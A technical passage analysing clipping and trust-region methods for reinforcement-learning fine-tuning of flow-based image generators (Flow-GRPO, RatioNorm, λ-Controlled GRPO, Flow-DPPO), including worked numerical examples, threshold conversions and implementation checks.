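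RatioNorm changes both clipping and gradient sizes. Multiplying its loss by 1/w would restore the gradient sizes of the mean-only version while keeping RatioNorm's clipping. Comparing that run with ordinary RatioNorm would show how much of the benefit comes from the change in gradient sizes.

### What the optimizer cancels

With an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, only the relative weights of the steps matter much. For each parameter, AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying the whole loss by ten makes both the numerator and the denominator ten times larger, so the update is almost unchanged.

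Suppose the early steps contribute +1 to one parameter's gradient and the late steps contribute −2, for a total of −1. Multiplying both by ten gives −10, which AdamW scales back to the same update. Tripling only the early contribution gives +1, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction.

AdamW doesn't fully cancel the overall gradient scale if the loss has other terms. In the three-step example, RatioNorm with the 1/h weight multiplies Flow-GRPO's gradients by 0.8 to 9.4. A KL penalty that isn't multiplied by this weight would keep its original size, so its coefficient β would need retuning. The overall scale also matters if the trainer caps the total gradient, as Lee and Ye do at 1.0, because it applies the cap before AdamW divides. When large low-noise gradients trigger the cap, it shrinks the high-noise gradients too.

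Wang and colleagues used lower learning rates for GRPO-Guard, including 0.0002 on FLUX.1-dev, and cite differences in ratio distributions and gradient sizes for their choice of settings. But under AdamW, larger gradients would not by themselves require a lower rate.

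## Calibrating the ratio from its predicted variance

A fixed weight doesn't adjust to how far the policy has moved at a denoising step. λ-Controlled GRPO, published in September 2026, measures that movement at every update. It uses the measurement to rescale each log-ratio so that the ratio has the same spread at every step, and to shrink the gradient of any step whose path variance λ exceeds a budget. The rescaling makes the effect of clipping predictable, but it also removes the policy's movement from the ratio, so drift is limited only by the budget, which is very loose.

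### The procedure

Wang and colleagues start from the known mean and variance of the mean-reduced log-ratio, log ρ. As before, w is the noise scale at the step and D is the number of latent coordinates.

1. For each sample, average ((μ_θ − μ_old)/w)² over the coordinates. This gives the center term, λ/D. Dividing by D again gives the variance term, λ/D².
2. Standardize the log-ratio: y = (log ρ + λ/(2D)) / √(λ/D² + δ), where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
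3. Convert the result to a ratio with a chosen log-variance ν: r̃ = exp(√ν·y − ν/2).
4. Use r̃ in PPO's clipped objective, with ν = ε².
5. Multiply the step's loss by min(1, √(τ/(λ/D + δ))), where λ/D is now the batch average and τ is the budget.

Subtracting ν/2 in the third step keeps the average of r̃ at about 1. The gradient calculation treats every λ as a constant, so training can't improve the objective by changing the normalization.

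Because r̃ has a standard deviation of about ε, the method can use ordinary clip ranges. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for text rendering and 0.1 for PickScore, where Flow-GRPO needs about 0.0001. (Their appendix gives ν as log(1 + ε)², which is 0.033 at ε = 0.2, compared with 0.04 for ε².)

The method computes λ from the current and old means, which are identical at the first update on a batch. It therefore doesn't wait for ratios to become unstable, but it also doesn't predict λ before the policy moves. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, use the same log-ratio formulas to choose how much fresh noise the sampler adds at each step. Their choice minimizes λ for a given velocity change and can be calculated before training starts.

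### Why the calibrated ratio no longer measures drift

The stored log-ratio is (√λ·u − λ/2)/D, where u is the sampled noise along the direction in which the policy moved. Adding λ/(2D) leaves √λ·u/D. The predicted standard deviation is √λ/D, so if δ is negligible,

y = (√λ·u/D) / (√λ/D) = u

The displacement cancels, and the calibrated ratio is exp(ε·u − ε²/2) whether the policy has moved a long way or hardly at all. For example, take a sample with u = 1.5 from a latent with 65,536 coordinates, and set ε = 0.2:

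| | Small movement, λ = 0.01 | Large movement, λ = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 1.16 | about 1/8,000 |
| Stored log-ratio | +0.0000022 | −0.000137 |
| After centering | +0.0000023 | +0.000137 |
| Predicted standard deviation | 0.0000015 | 0.0000916 |
| Standardized value | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Calibrated ratio | 1.32 | 1.32 |

If the image has a high reward, clipping removes its gradient in both cases, because 1.32 is above 1.2.

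The ordinary ratio responds to drift, though unevenly. Wu and colleagues prove that it is always more likely to leave the clip range as the displacement d of the mean grows, under a condition that holds for any ε up to about 0.84. RatioNorm keeps this property because its log-ratio is ‖d‖·u/D. Calibration loses it because it divides by each sample's own displacement.

The constant δ complicates this. With it, the standardized value is

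y = u·√(λ/D² / (λ/D² + δ))

For a large latent, λ/D² is so small that an apparently harmless constant can dominate. Wang and colleagues don't give a value for δ. A common choice for such constants is 10⁻⁸, which equals λ/D² only when λ reaches 43 in a latent with 65,536 coordinates. These are the shares of samples above the upper bound, with the calibrated ratio at ε = 0.2 and RatioNorm at t = 0.1 with its usual range of 0.000002:

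| λ | RatioNorm | Calibrated, δ negligible | Calibrated, δ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically none | 16% | practically none |
| 1 | 4% | 16% | practically none |
| 36 | 38% | 16% | 7% |
| 400 | 46% | 16% | 14% |

A large δ therefore restores some sensitivity to drift, but someone training a model would probably never think to tune it. With a negligible δ, rounding differences between sampling and training would act like a tiny policy change at the first update, and calibration would magnify them until about 31% of the samples fell outside the clip range.

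Clipping can also remove the wrong gradients. Because the method treats λ as a constant, its gradient moves the mean along A·(wz − d), just as the ordinary ratio's gradient does. For a high-reward image, this moves the policy further from the old one only if u exceeds √λ. At λ = 22, that threshold is 4.7 standard deviations, but clipping begins at about 1, so nearly all the high-reward gradients it removes would have moved the policy back toward the old one. Clipping also removes about 16% of the low-reward samples, whose gradients move the policy further away. Since it removes similar shares of the gradients in both directions, it does little overall to keep the policy near the old one.

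The clip would respond to drift again if every centered log-ratio were divided by the standard deviation expected at the budget, √(τ/D), instead of the sample's own. With ε = 0.2, the share above the upper bound would be 2% at a quarter of the budget, 16% at the budget and 31% at four times the budget. This is equivalent to the mean-only version of RatioNorm with a clip range of about 0.0004 at τ = 0.0103, so it would require no new method.

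### What the clip fractions on FLUX.1-dev mean

On FLUX.1-dev, λ-Controlled GRPO had average clip fractions of 0.089 with PickScore as the reward, 0.060 for text rendering and 0.100 for GenEval. These were about a tenth of the fractions for Flow-GRPO and RatioNorm. Wang and colleagues call this their most stable finding across models.

As they note, the fractions describe the method's surrogate ratio, which undercuts most of the finding. Suppose a batch has λ = 36 at some step. With Flow-GRPO's ratio and ε = 0.0001, 97% of the samples lie below the lower bound. After calibration, 31% lie outside the clip range, or 13% if δ is 10⁻⁸. The images and both policies are the same in each case, so the fall doesn't show whether training has become more stable.

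A trainer can in fact choose the clip fraction by choosing ν. With ε = 0.2 and a negligible δ, the values in the paper's proposed sensitivity test would give:

| ν | Share outside the clip range |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.04 (= ε²) | 31% |
| 0.09 | 50% |

The reported clipping fractions are lower than the formula predicts. With ν = ε², about 31% of samples should be clipped at every update after the first, for both clip ranges in the paper. At the first update, every calibrated ratio equals exp(−ν/2), or 0.98 at ε = 0.2, so none are clipped. The predicted average is therefore 16% with two updates per batch, and higher with more.

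The constant δ could account for the difference. If δ were twice the typical variance term, the clip fraction after the first update would be about 8%. Counting only the samples that lose their gradients would also give about 8% with two updates per batch, but the other methods' fractions suggest that the code counts every ratio outside the range. If δ is the reason, the low fractions contain some information about λ, but only relative to an arbitrary constant.

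### How the budget works

The budget comes from effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, derive the usual approximation, N/(1 + Var W), for N samples with weights W that average 1. The weight of a whole image is the product of its ratios at all the denoising steps considered. If each step has a fixed λ, the variance of this product is exp(Σλ) − 1, and the share of samples retained is

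q = exp(−Σλ)

Wang and colleagues choose q and divide the allowed total equally among the late steps. To retain 95% over five late steps, the total is −log 0.95 = 0.0513, so

τ = 0.0513/5 ≈ 0.0103

For PickScore they use a stricter share of 99%, which gives τ ≈ 0.0020.

Elvira and colleagues warn that the approximation is loose. It gives the same answer regardless of the quantity being estimated, and never falls below one sample, even when the estimate has infinite variance. A much larger problem is that the budget's units don't match, because the formula for q needs the full path variance λ, while the algorithm compares τ with λ/D.

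With 65,536 coordinates, a step reaches the text-rendering budget only when λ is about 672. If all five late steps were at this limit, the retained share would be exp(−3,362), effectively zero, when calculated from the true ratios, and 99.9999% when calculated from the averaged ratios. Neither is close to the intended 95%, so the retained share is at best a way to choose a value for τ.

In the text-rendering run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the budget was too loose to have any effect at the selected checkpoint. The average λ/D over the late steps was 0.000332, or 3% of the budget. Even if one step had accounted for the entire late-step total, its λ/D would have been 0.0017, still under the budget, so the damping weight was 1 at every late step. If the latent had 65,536 coordinates, the average λ was still about 22, which means the policy had moved far relative to the noise, and neither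 clipping nor damping was doing much to stop it.

The PickScore run did exceed its tighter budget, at two of the three saved checkpoints:

| Training step | Late-step average of λ/D | Relative to budget | Damping weight at that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.00465 | 2.3 times | 0.66 |
| 60 | 0.00019 | 0.1 times | 1 |
| 80 | 0.00334 | 1.7 times | 0.78 |

This contradicts the abstract's claim that the method keeps late-step path variance within its intended budget. The main text makes the weaker claim that the variance stays near the budget.

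A denoising step can still exceed the budget because damping only weakens its gradient. A step at 100 times the budget keeps a tenth of its gradient. Damping also shrinks gradients that would bring the policy back as much as those that push it away, and it has no effect at the first update, when λ is zero. If every step exceeds the budget by the same factor, AdamW cancels most of the effect. Damping works best when a few steps have moved much further than the rest, because it then reduces their share of the update.

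Calibration weakens gradients too. When δ is negligible, calibration multiplies the gradient of the true log-ratio by ε/√λ, so samples where the policy has moved further count for less. After the first update, this also cancels the noise schedule's effect on gradient size, leaving a gradient proportional to z·∇v_θ/‖Δv‖, where Δv is the change in predicted velocity. At the first update, λ is zero and δ alone sets the scale. With δ = 10⁻¹² and 65,536 coordinates, the multiplier is about 90 times larger at the first update than at a later one with λ = 36. The first update would then dominate training, and neither clipping nor damping can act on it.

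### Penalizing path variance directly

Wang and colleagues also test a version that adds a penalty on λ to the loss, to maximize the reward objective while keeping the late-step average of λ/D at or below the budget τ. The penalty grows smoothly with the excess over τ, and a multiplier β controls its strength. After each update, β rises if a running average of λ/D is above τ plus a small margin, and falls if it is below. In this version the gradient does pass through λ, so the penalty pulls the current means directly towards the old ones.

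According to Ping and colleagues' formula, λ is twice the KL divergence from the old policy, so this version closely resembles a method that the original PPO paper presented as an alternative to clipping. Schulman and colleagues penalized the same divergence. They doubled the penalty's coefficient when the divergence rose above 1.5 times a target and halved it when the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5. Clipping scored somewhat better in their robot tasks, but the ratios in those tasks did not have the problems that ratios have in flow models.

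Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on the small debugging version of Stable Diffusion 3, using three pairs of runs with matching seeds. The penalty reduced the average λ/D at the final denoising step from 0.998 to 0.166, and the compressibility reward improved for every seed. This is good evidence that a trainer can control λ on a toy task without sacrificing the reward, but weaker evidence that the control is tight enough. λ itself would still be very large if the latent had about 16,400 coordinates, as in the audit, since it would have fallen from about 16,000 to 2,700.

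The penalty limits drift more directly than damping does because it can reverse drift. However, it requires extra settings for β and introduces a delay while β adjusts. Wang and colleagues chose the simpler damping weight for their main method and kept the penalty only as a comparison in the larger experiments.

### When the two policies add different noise

All of these calculations assume that the current and old policies add the same amount of noise at each step, as they do under a fixed schedule. Some methods for training robot controllers do not meet this assumption. *ReinFlow* (2025) trains the flow policy together with a second network that sets the noise level. One version of *π_RL* (2025) does the same. Its noise level depends on the robot's observations and the partly denoised action, and the noise network is discarded after training.

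In such a method, the ratio can change even when the mean does not. If an image model with 65,536 coordinates increased its noise by 1% without moving its mean, the estimated λ would be zero, but the true log-ratio would have a mean of about −6.4 and a variance of about 13, roughly what a λ of 13 would produce. The method would not correct for the shift, and the damping weight would stay at 1. The effect should be smaller for robot actions, which have far fewer coordinates, but a correct calibration would still have to account for the change in noise variance.

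## Clipping on the exact divergence between policies

λ-Controlled GRPO removes the policy's movement from the ratio before clipping it. Flow-DPPO, which Ping and colleagues published in June 2026, uses that movement as the test for clipping. At each denoising step it computes the KL divergence between the old and current policies, and once this passes a threshold it blocks the gradients that seem likely to increase it. The importance ratio still multiplies the advantage in the objective, as in PPO, but in the clipping test it only indicates which gradients to block.

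### The ratio as a single sample

A trust region is a limit on how far an update may move the policy from the one that generated the data. The theory behind it usually measures this distance by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. TV is half the average of |r − 1| over samples from the old policy:

TV = ½·E|r − 1|

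PPO makes each clipping decision by comparing |r − 1| for a single sampled step with the clip range, without computing this average.

At a KL divergence of 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1, the average of |r − 1| is 0.77, but r varies with the noise draw u. A draw of u = 0.5 gives r = 1, the same value as for an unchanged policy, while u = 2 gives r = 4.5. Ping and colleagues describe this variation using the log-ratio, which has a standard deviation of 1 at this divergence. A clip range of 0.2 allows only log-ratios from about −0.22 to 0.18, so about 86% of samples fall outside it, and the noise determines which ones.

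The objection is sound for a correctly summed ratio, but it describes Flow-GRPO less well because Flow-GRPO averages over coordinates. Ping and colleagues write on their project page that the noise is as large as the signal "in high dimensions", but by their own formula the log-ratio's standard deviation is √(2·KL) however many coordinates the latent has. The number of coordinates does change the effect of averaging. With 65,536 coordinates and ε = 0.0001, practically no averaged ratio leaves the clip range at a KL of 0.5, so Flow-GRPO almost never clips there, at random or otherwise. Chance affects clipping most at a KL of about 6.6, where half the samples lie below the lower bound.

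Nor does noise make clipping useless, since the same one-sample test worked well on the robot tasks in the original PPO paper.

### From language models to Gaussian steps

Qi, Zhou and colleagues first raised this objection in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for language models, where an action is a choice of token. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2 and PPO treats this as a large change. If another token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, its ratio is 0.83, which is inside a clip range of 0.2, even though its probability has changed by 150 times as much. Ratio limits are therefore too lenient with common tokens and too strict with rare ones, which *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes as often exploratory.

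Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio limit with a limit on divergence, and their method, DPPO, trained more efficiently and stably than their GRPO baselines. But DPPO has to approximate the divergence, because storing a distribution over more than 100,000 tokens for every position takes too much memory. One approximation uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, and another uses only the most probable tokens.

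Flow models need no approximation. At each step both policies are Gaussians with the same variance, so the KL divergence is exactly

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_old‖² / (2w²) = λ/2

where w is the noise scale at that step. As with RatioNorm, the trainer has to store the old policy's mean at each step, but it already computes the current one, so the divergence costs almost nothing.

TV follows from the KL divergence: TV = 2Φ(√(KL/2)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Limiting one therefore limits the other. The result is exact for a given latent, but it does not cover latents that the batch did not visit.

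### The policy-improvement bound

The theoretical case for limiting divergence comes from a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward, J. Suppose generation has N random denoising steps, the only reward comes at the end, and its absolute value never exceeds R_max. Ping and colleagues prove that

J(current) − J(old) ≥ L − 2·R_max·N(N − 1)·TV_max²

L is the improvement estimated from the old policy's images:

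L = E[R·Σ(r_k − 1)]

where R is an image's reward and r_k is the ratio at step k. This estimate adds up the effects of changing each step separately. In reality a change at one step also alters what the later steps do, and the subtracted term limits the resulting error. TV_max is the largest TV at any step and any latent. The penalty grows with the square of the number of steps because each step can interact with every later one, and there are N(N − 1)/2 such pairs.

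The bound is very loose. With 10 steps and a reward between 0 and 1, the factor in front of TV_max² is 180, and with 40 steps it is 3,120. If the KL divergence were 0.5 everywhere, the penalty for 10 steps would be about 26, although the reward can't change by more than 1. A penalty below 0.01 would require a KL of at most about 0.00017. Ping and colleagues also derive a penalty that grows only linearly, 4·R_max times the expected sum of the TVs over the steps. This penalty is smaller for large policy changes, but it is still about 15 in this example.

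So the bound gives a reason to limit divergence but little help in choosing the limit. Ping and colleagues also write that enforcing their threshold ensures monotonic improvement, which does not follow, for several reasons:

- The bound uses raw rewards, while training uses advantages standardized within each group.
- It needs the largest divergence over all latents, while the algorithm checks only the sampled ones.
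- Blocking a gradient does not stop other samples from moving the policy past the threshold, because all steps share the same weights.
- In their experiments only three denoising steps per image were random. At a deterministic step, any change in the output makes the TV equal to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### The mask

For each sampled step, Flow-DPPO replaces PPO's clipped objective with M·r·A. The mask M is always 1 while the KL divergence is at or below a threshold δ. Above δ, it depends on the advantage and the ratio:

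| Advantage | Ratio | Effect of the gradient on the step's probability | Gradient when KL exceeds δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 | Raises it further above its old value | Blocked |
| Positive | Below 1 | Raises it back towards its old value | Kept |
| Negative | Above 1 | Lowers it back towards its old value | Kept |
| Negative | Below 1 | Lowers it further below its old value | Blocked |

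PPO removes gradients in the same two cases, but only when the ratio itself is outside the clip range. The mask uses the ratio only to determine whether it is above or below 1. Averaging the log-ratio over coordinates does not change which side of 1 the ratio is on, so the averaging that disables Flow-GRPO's upper bound does not affect the mask.

Take a high-reward image at a step where λ = 4 and the noise along the direction of movement is u = 2.5. The latent has 65,536 coordinates. The mask uses the KL divergence averaged over coordinates and a threshold of 0.00001, as in the training library verl-omni:

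| | Ratio clipping in Flow-GRPO | Flow-DPPO's mask |
|---|---|---|
| True value | log r = +3, so r is about 20 | KL = 2 |
| Value after averaging | ratio of 1.000046 | 0.000031 |
| Limit | 1.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Gradient | Kept | Blocked |

The current policy is about 20 times more likely than the old one to take this step, yet Flow-GRPO still pushes its probability higher.

PPO's clipping can also remove a gradient that the mask keeps, if the code sums the log-ratio and uses ε = 0.2. At λ = 0.04 and u = 1.5, the ratio is 1.32, so PPO removes a high-reward image's gradient. The mask keeps that gradient because the KL divergence is 0.02, far below the mask's limit of about 0.66 for the whole latent.

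In Ping and colleagues' method, noise no longer affects whether the policy has left the trust region, but it still affects which gradients the mask blocks. At λ = 4, a high-reward image with u = 2.5 loses its gradient, while one with u = 0.5 keeps it, although the policy has moved equally far in both cases. Ping and colleagues criticize ratio clipping for this kind of dependence on noise.

### A more accurate test of direction

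Ping and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the ratio with 1 is only a rough way to tell whether a gradient will increase the divergence. Treating the mean at one latent as free to move, they calculate that a small gradient step increases it when

A·(log r − KL) > 0

A high-reward image moves the current mean towards the sampled latent. The ratio r exceeds 1 when the sample is closer to the current mean than to the old one, which means it lies past their midpoint, measured along the direction from the old mean to the current one. If the sample is still short of the current mean, moving towards it brings the policy back towards the old one. The update moves the policy further away only when the sample lies beyond the current mean, which is the condition log r > KL.

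For example, at λ = 4 and u = 1.5, log r is 1 and the KL divergence is 2. Here the original mask blocks the gradient from a high-reward image, although that gradient would move the policy back toward the old one. For a low-reward image with the same noise, the mask keeps a gradient that would push the policy further away. Under the Gaussian formula, the two tests disagree on 2% of samples at λ = 0.01, 15% at λ = 1, and at most about 16% at any λ. The more accurate test needs no new settings, but the code must either sum both log r and the KL divergence over coordinates or average both.

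It also applies only to very small steps. Nearly all of the noise in a large latent is perpendicular to the direction the policy has moved, so a larger gradient step also moves the mean perpendicular to that direction. In a latent with 65,536 coordinates at λ = 1, this perpendicular movement typically outweighs the first-order effect once one sample's gradient moves the mean by more than about 0.01 noise standard deviations.

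A further proposal accounts for this by predicting the KL divergence after the update and blocking the gradient if the prediction exceeds δ. As written, this rule would be worse than the original mask because it can block updates that reduce the divergence. If the divergence is three times the threshold and an update would reduce it to twice the threshold, the rule blocks the update. Ping and colleagues state that the rule reduces to their original mask as the learning rate approaches zero, but in that limit the predicted divergence equals the current one, so the rule blocks every gradient when the divergence exceeds δ, including those that would reduce it. Requiring the predicted divergence to also exceed the current one would fix this. Ping and colleagues did not test either refinement.

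### What happens without the asymmetry

Ping and colleagues also tested a mask that drops the asymmetric condition and blocks every gradient above the threshold. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval2 with Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS), a sampler by Feng Wang and Zihao Yu (2025) that adds less noise than Flow-GRPO's. Training collapsed. They explain that samples outside the trust region contributed no gradient, so nothing pulled the policy back.

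The group of four signs from the earlier example shows how the asymmetric mask does this. At a large λ, nearly all ratios are below 1, so the mask blocks the gradients of the two worst signs and keeps those of the two best, whose advantages are +1.34 and +0.45. Each sign's gradient includes a pull towards the old mean in proportion to its advantage. Without a mask, the four pulls would roughly cancel because the advantages add up to zero, and the symmetric mask would remove all four. The asymmetric mask keeps only the two positive ones, which add up to a net pull of +1.79 towards the old policy.

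Flow-GRPO's lower clip bound produces a similar pull, but mainly at low-noise steps where λ is already large. The mask produces it at any step where the divergence exceeds δ.

In the same setting, Ping and colleagues compared thresholds of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. The looser one made training less stable and the final result worse. The tighter one slowed learning at first but gave a slightly better final result.

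The mask also does not replace the KL penalty against the pretrained model. When FLUX.2 klein was trained on several rewards at once, adding that penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced early over-optimization of PickScore and HPSv2 and raised the final GenEval2 score. The method's code was released in the UniRL framework, which does not yet include this penalty, according to its documentation.

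### Training on each batch twice

The strongest evidence for the mask comes from runs that trained on each image twice. The standard setting was one training pass over 64 groups of 16 generated images. Ping and colleagues compared this with two passes over 64 groups and with two passes over 32 groups, which requires generating half as many images. With two passes, Flow-GRPO and its CPS version stalled or got worse, while both versions of Flow-DPPO kept improving.

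Reuse is a good test because neither clipping nor the mask can act before the policy has changed. The main experiments made only one pass, and Ping and colleagues describe two passes as two consecutive gradient steps. If each pass was a single step, the old and current policies were identical throughout the main runs, the KL divergence was zero, and the mask can't explain the results. More likely, the trainer split each batch into several updates, which they describe as the usual practice. An example configuration in UniRL's documentation, with the same learning rate as their runs, uses two updates per batch.

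The reuse experiment changed both the type of limit and its strictness. The averaged KL divergence is minus the mean of the stored log-ratio, so its threshold is directly comparable to Flow-GRPO's clip range. With ε = 10⁻⁴, half the samples fall below the lower bound when the averaged KL reaches 10⁻⁴. The paper gives a threshold of 10⁻⁷ for Flow-DPPO with Flow-GRPO's sampler. If this threshold applies to the averaged KL, the mask acts at a divergence 1,000 times smaller than 10⁻⁴.

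The result therefore shows that a limit that restrains the policy makes reuse safer, but it doesn't show that the noise in single ratios was the cause of the problem. A fairer baseline would correct the left shift and tighten the clip range until the policy moved about as far per batch as under Flow-DPPO. GRPO-Guard would have been a natural candidate, but Ping and colleagues report no reuse results for it.

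### The missing division in the algorithm

Flow-DPPO's printed algorithm does not match its formula for the divergence. The formula divides the squared displacement of the mean by twice the noise variance, 2w², but the algorithm compares the undivided squared displacement with δ. Flow-DPPO's appendix describes this comparison as equivalent to a limit on TV "up to a monotone rescaling". That is true at a single step, but the rescaling depends on w, which changes from step to step, so no single threshold can make the two versions equivalent at all steps.

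The table below uses Flow-GRPO's noise schedule with a step size of 0.1. Both versions have the same limit at t = 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.5:

| Time t | Noise scale w | With division: largest displacement | With division: largest KL | Without division: largest displacement | Without division: largest KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
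| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 4.5 |

With the division, the mask allows the same KL divergence at every denoising step, so the mean can move much less at low noise. Omitting the division lets the mean move equally far at every step, but the KL divergence allowed then differs by up to a factor of 81 between steps.

Only the version with the division follows from the theory. In another appendix, Ping and colleagues say they kept the division because it tightens the limit at late steps, where small velocity changes affect the output most. They note that Wang and Yu dropped it for numerical stability. The version without the division is also a reasonable rule. It measures movement in the units of the latent, as RatioNorm does, and under this schedule it limits the velocity change equally at steps of the same size.

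It is only partly clear from the released software which version a trainer will get. UniRL's documentation describes a mask based on the KL divergence and the advantage but does not mention the division. In verl-omni, a separate implementation, the division is an option called `add_kl_coefficient`, which both example scripts turn on, according to the library's *FlowDPPO Trainer* (2026). Unlike the paper's formula, verl-omni's description of the algorithm also averages the squared displacement over coordinates. The GRPO-Guard code in the same library (Bytedance, 2026) computes the identical quantity, averaged and divided by 2w², as the correction that RatioNorm adds to the log-ratio, so someone who runs GRPO-Guard there already has the number the mask needs.

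The paper's thresholds aren't enough to determine which version produced its results. Ping and colleagues set δ ten times higher for CPS than for Flow-GRPO's sampler and attribute this to different scaling factors. With the division, however, a given KL divergence means the same thing for both samplers. At their noise level of 0.8, a velocity change at t = 0.92 on the warped ten-step grid gives CPS a value about 1.2 times higher than Flow-GRPO's sampler with the division and 2.2 times higher without it, and neither figure is close to ten.

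The choice probably affected their experiments less than the table suggests, because they trained only on random steps from the first half of generation. On the same warped grid, Flow-GRPO's noise variance falls about 3.6-fold between the second and fifth steps, compared with 81-fold in the table. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how either version would behave at low-noise steps, where the two differ most and Flow-GRPO's clipping is most lopsided.

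## Setting the thresholds and implementing a correction

The published limits for Flow-GRPO and the methods that correct it range from 0.0000001 to 0.2. Each limit applies to a different quantity, so they can't be compared directly. A more useful comparison is how far the policy can move before each limit takes effect.

### What the published settings measure

The table converts each setting into a KL divergence between the old and current policies at one denoising step. The values are for a latent with 65,536 coordinates and Flow-GRPO's noise schedule at t = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. A clip range counts as taking effect when a sixth of the samples cross a bound.

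| Method | Setting | What the number limits | KL at which it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 10⁻⁴ | Averaged log-ratio | 3.8, lower bound only |
| GRPO-Guard | 2 × 10⁻⁶ or 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Averaged log-ratio, recentred and in latent units | 0.18 or 0.70 |
| λ-Controlled GRPO | 0.2 or 0.1 | Log-ratio rescaled to a fixed spread | None, since it clips the same share at any KL |
| Flow-DPPO | 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶ | KL divergence per coordinate | 0.007 or 0.07 |

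The Flow-DPPO row is for code that averages the divergence over coordinates, as verl-omni does. GRPO-Guard's figures apply only at this noise level, because its range allows a larger KL when the noise is lower.

Copying a clip range from one method to another can disable clipping. With Flow-GRPO's range of 10⁻⁴, RatioNorm would not start clipping at t = 0.5 until the KL reached about 440. Copying in the other direction does less harm. RatioNorm's range of 2 × 10⁻⁶, applied to Flow-GRPO's averaged ratio, allows true ratios from 0.88 to 1.14, which is close to ordinary PPO with a clip range of 0.13. The upper bound would then work, but the left shift would still push most low-noise samples below the lower bound.

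*GRPO-Guard* uses a clip range of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for text rendering and GenEval, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for PickScore. Wang and colleagues call the PickScore value a "smaller clip range", but it is twice as wide. "Smaller" is probably a slip, because they changed the range on the grounds that PickScore training showed relatively little reward hacking, which fits a wider range. Ping and colleagues used 4 × 10⁻⁶ for all their GRPO-Guard runs, including those that trained only on GenEval2, so their GRPO-Guard baseline had looser clipping than the original GenEval runs.

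Wang and colleagues chose the tighter value, 0.1, for λ-Controlled GRPO with PickScore. This choice has little effect because the method clips about the same share of samples at either value. Halving the range mainly halves the gradient, and AdamW cancels most of that reduction.

### Adjusting for resolution

Increasing the image size from 512 to 1,024 pixels a side quadruples the number of coordinates in Stable Diffusion 3.5's latent, from 65,536 to 262,144. If an update moves the mean by the same typical amount per coordinate at both sizes, the averaged log-ratio shifts left by the same amount, but its spread halves because it averages over four times as many noise draws.

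RatioNorm removes the shift, so only the spread matters. If m is the root-mean-square movement per coordinate, the spread is m/√D, and a clip range that puts the bounds k standard deviations from the centre is

ε = k·m/√D

At 512 pixels, a movement of m = 0.000512 gives a spread of 2 × 10⁻⁶. GRPO-Guard's narrower range is also 2 × 10⁻⁶, so 16% of samples cross each bound. At 1,024 pixels the spread falls to 10⁻⁶, which puts the same bounds two standard deviations out, and only 2.3% of samples cross each one. Halving the range to 10⁻⁶ brings the share back to 16%.

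The same movement per coordinate also quadruples the KL divergence of the whole latent. A trainer who wants to keep the KL constant has to divide the range by four instead, to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The first rule makes sense if clipping is meant to protect the appearance of the image, and the second follows from trust-region theory. The other methods need different adjustments:

| Method | Same movement per coordinate | Same KL for the whole latent |
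|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | No single range works | Divide the range by 4 |
| RatioNorm | Divide the range by 2 | Divide the range by 4 |
| λ-Controlled GRPO | Keep the range and budget, divide the constant in the denominator by 4 | Keep the range, divide the budget by 4 and the constant by 16 |
| Flow-DPPO, averaged KL | Keep the threshold | Divide the threshold by 4 |

No single clipping range works for Flow-GRPO in the first case because the importance ratio's shift stays the same while its spread shrinks, which makes the upper bound even harder to reach.

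RatioNorm's range also depends on the number of denoising steps. Doubling the number of steps halves the step size, so the same velocity change moves the mean half as far, and the range must also be halved.

### Implementing a correction

The order matters because an error in an early step can look like a badly chosen threshold later.

1. Check whether the code sums or averages the log-probability. The shape of the output doesn't show this, since both versions give one number per image at each step. The value does. For a freshly sampled latent, the squared term is about −0.5 if the code averages it and about −32,768 if it sums over 65,536 coordinates. Some code adds a normalizing constant, which changes the average by only a unit or two. A value near −w², where w is the noise scale, means that the code has left out the division by 2w².

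2. Store the old policy's means in float32, the standard 32-bit number format. The instructions by Liu and colleagues for the official Flow-GRPO code recommend 48 groups of 24 images per batch. With ten denoising steps and 65,536 coordinates, the means take up about 3 GB, spread over all the GPUs.

3. Confirm that the ratio is 1 before the first update. Liu and colleagues suggest first setting the noise to zero and checking that the images look normal, which tests the sampler itself. If the ratio then differs from 1, they suggest looking for differences between the sampling and training code, such as the use of `torch.compile`, a tool that speeds up a model by compiling it. The tolerance of this check has to suit the correction. An error of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is half of Flow-GRPO's clip range but 25 times GRPO-Guard's.

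4. Apply the correction. For RatioNorm, the simplest method is to skip the log-probabilities and average (μ_θ − μ_old)·(x_s − μ_old)/w over the coordinates. This is the quantity that remains after RatioNorm's recentring and rescaling, so the code can't mix up sums and averages. It also avoids subtracting two nearly equal log-probabilities.

5. Log the upper and lower clip fractions with the breakdown described earlier. For Flow-DPPO, log the share of gradients that the mask blocks.

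The noise scale in step 4 is easy to get wrong. Bytedance describe the variable `std_dev_t` in verl-omni's sampler as the standard deviation used to compute the next latent, but the library's GRPO-Guard formula multiplies it by √−dt, the square root of the step size, to get the full noise scale. With a step size of 0.1, leaving out this factor makes w about three times too large and λ ten times too small. A quick test is to check that w equals the standard deviation of x_s − μ_old over the coordinates.

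### Numerical precision

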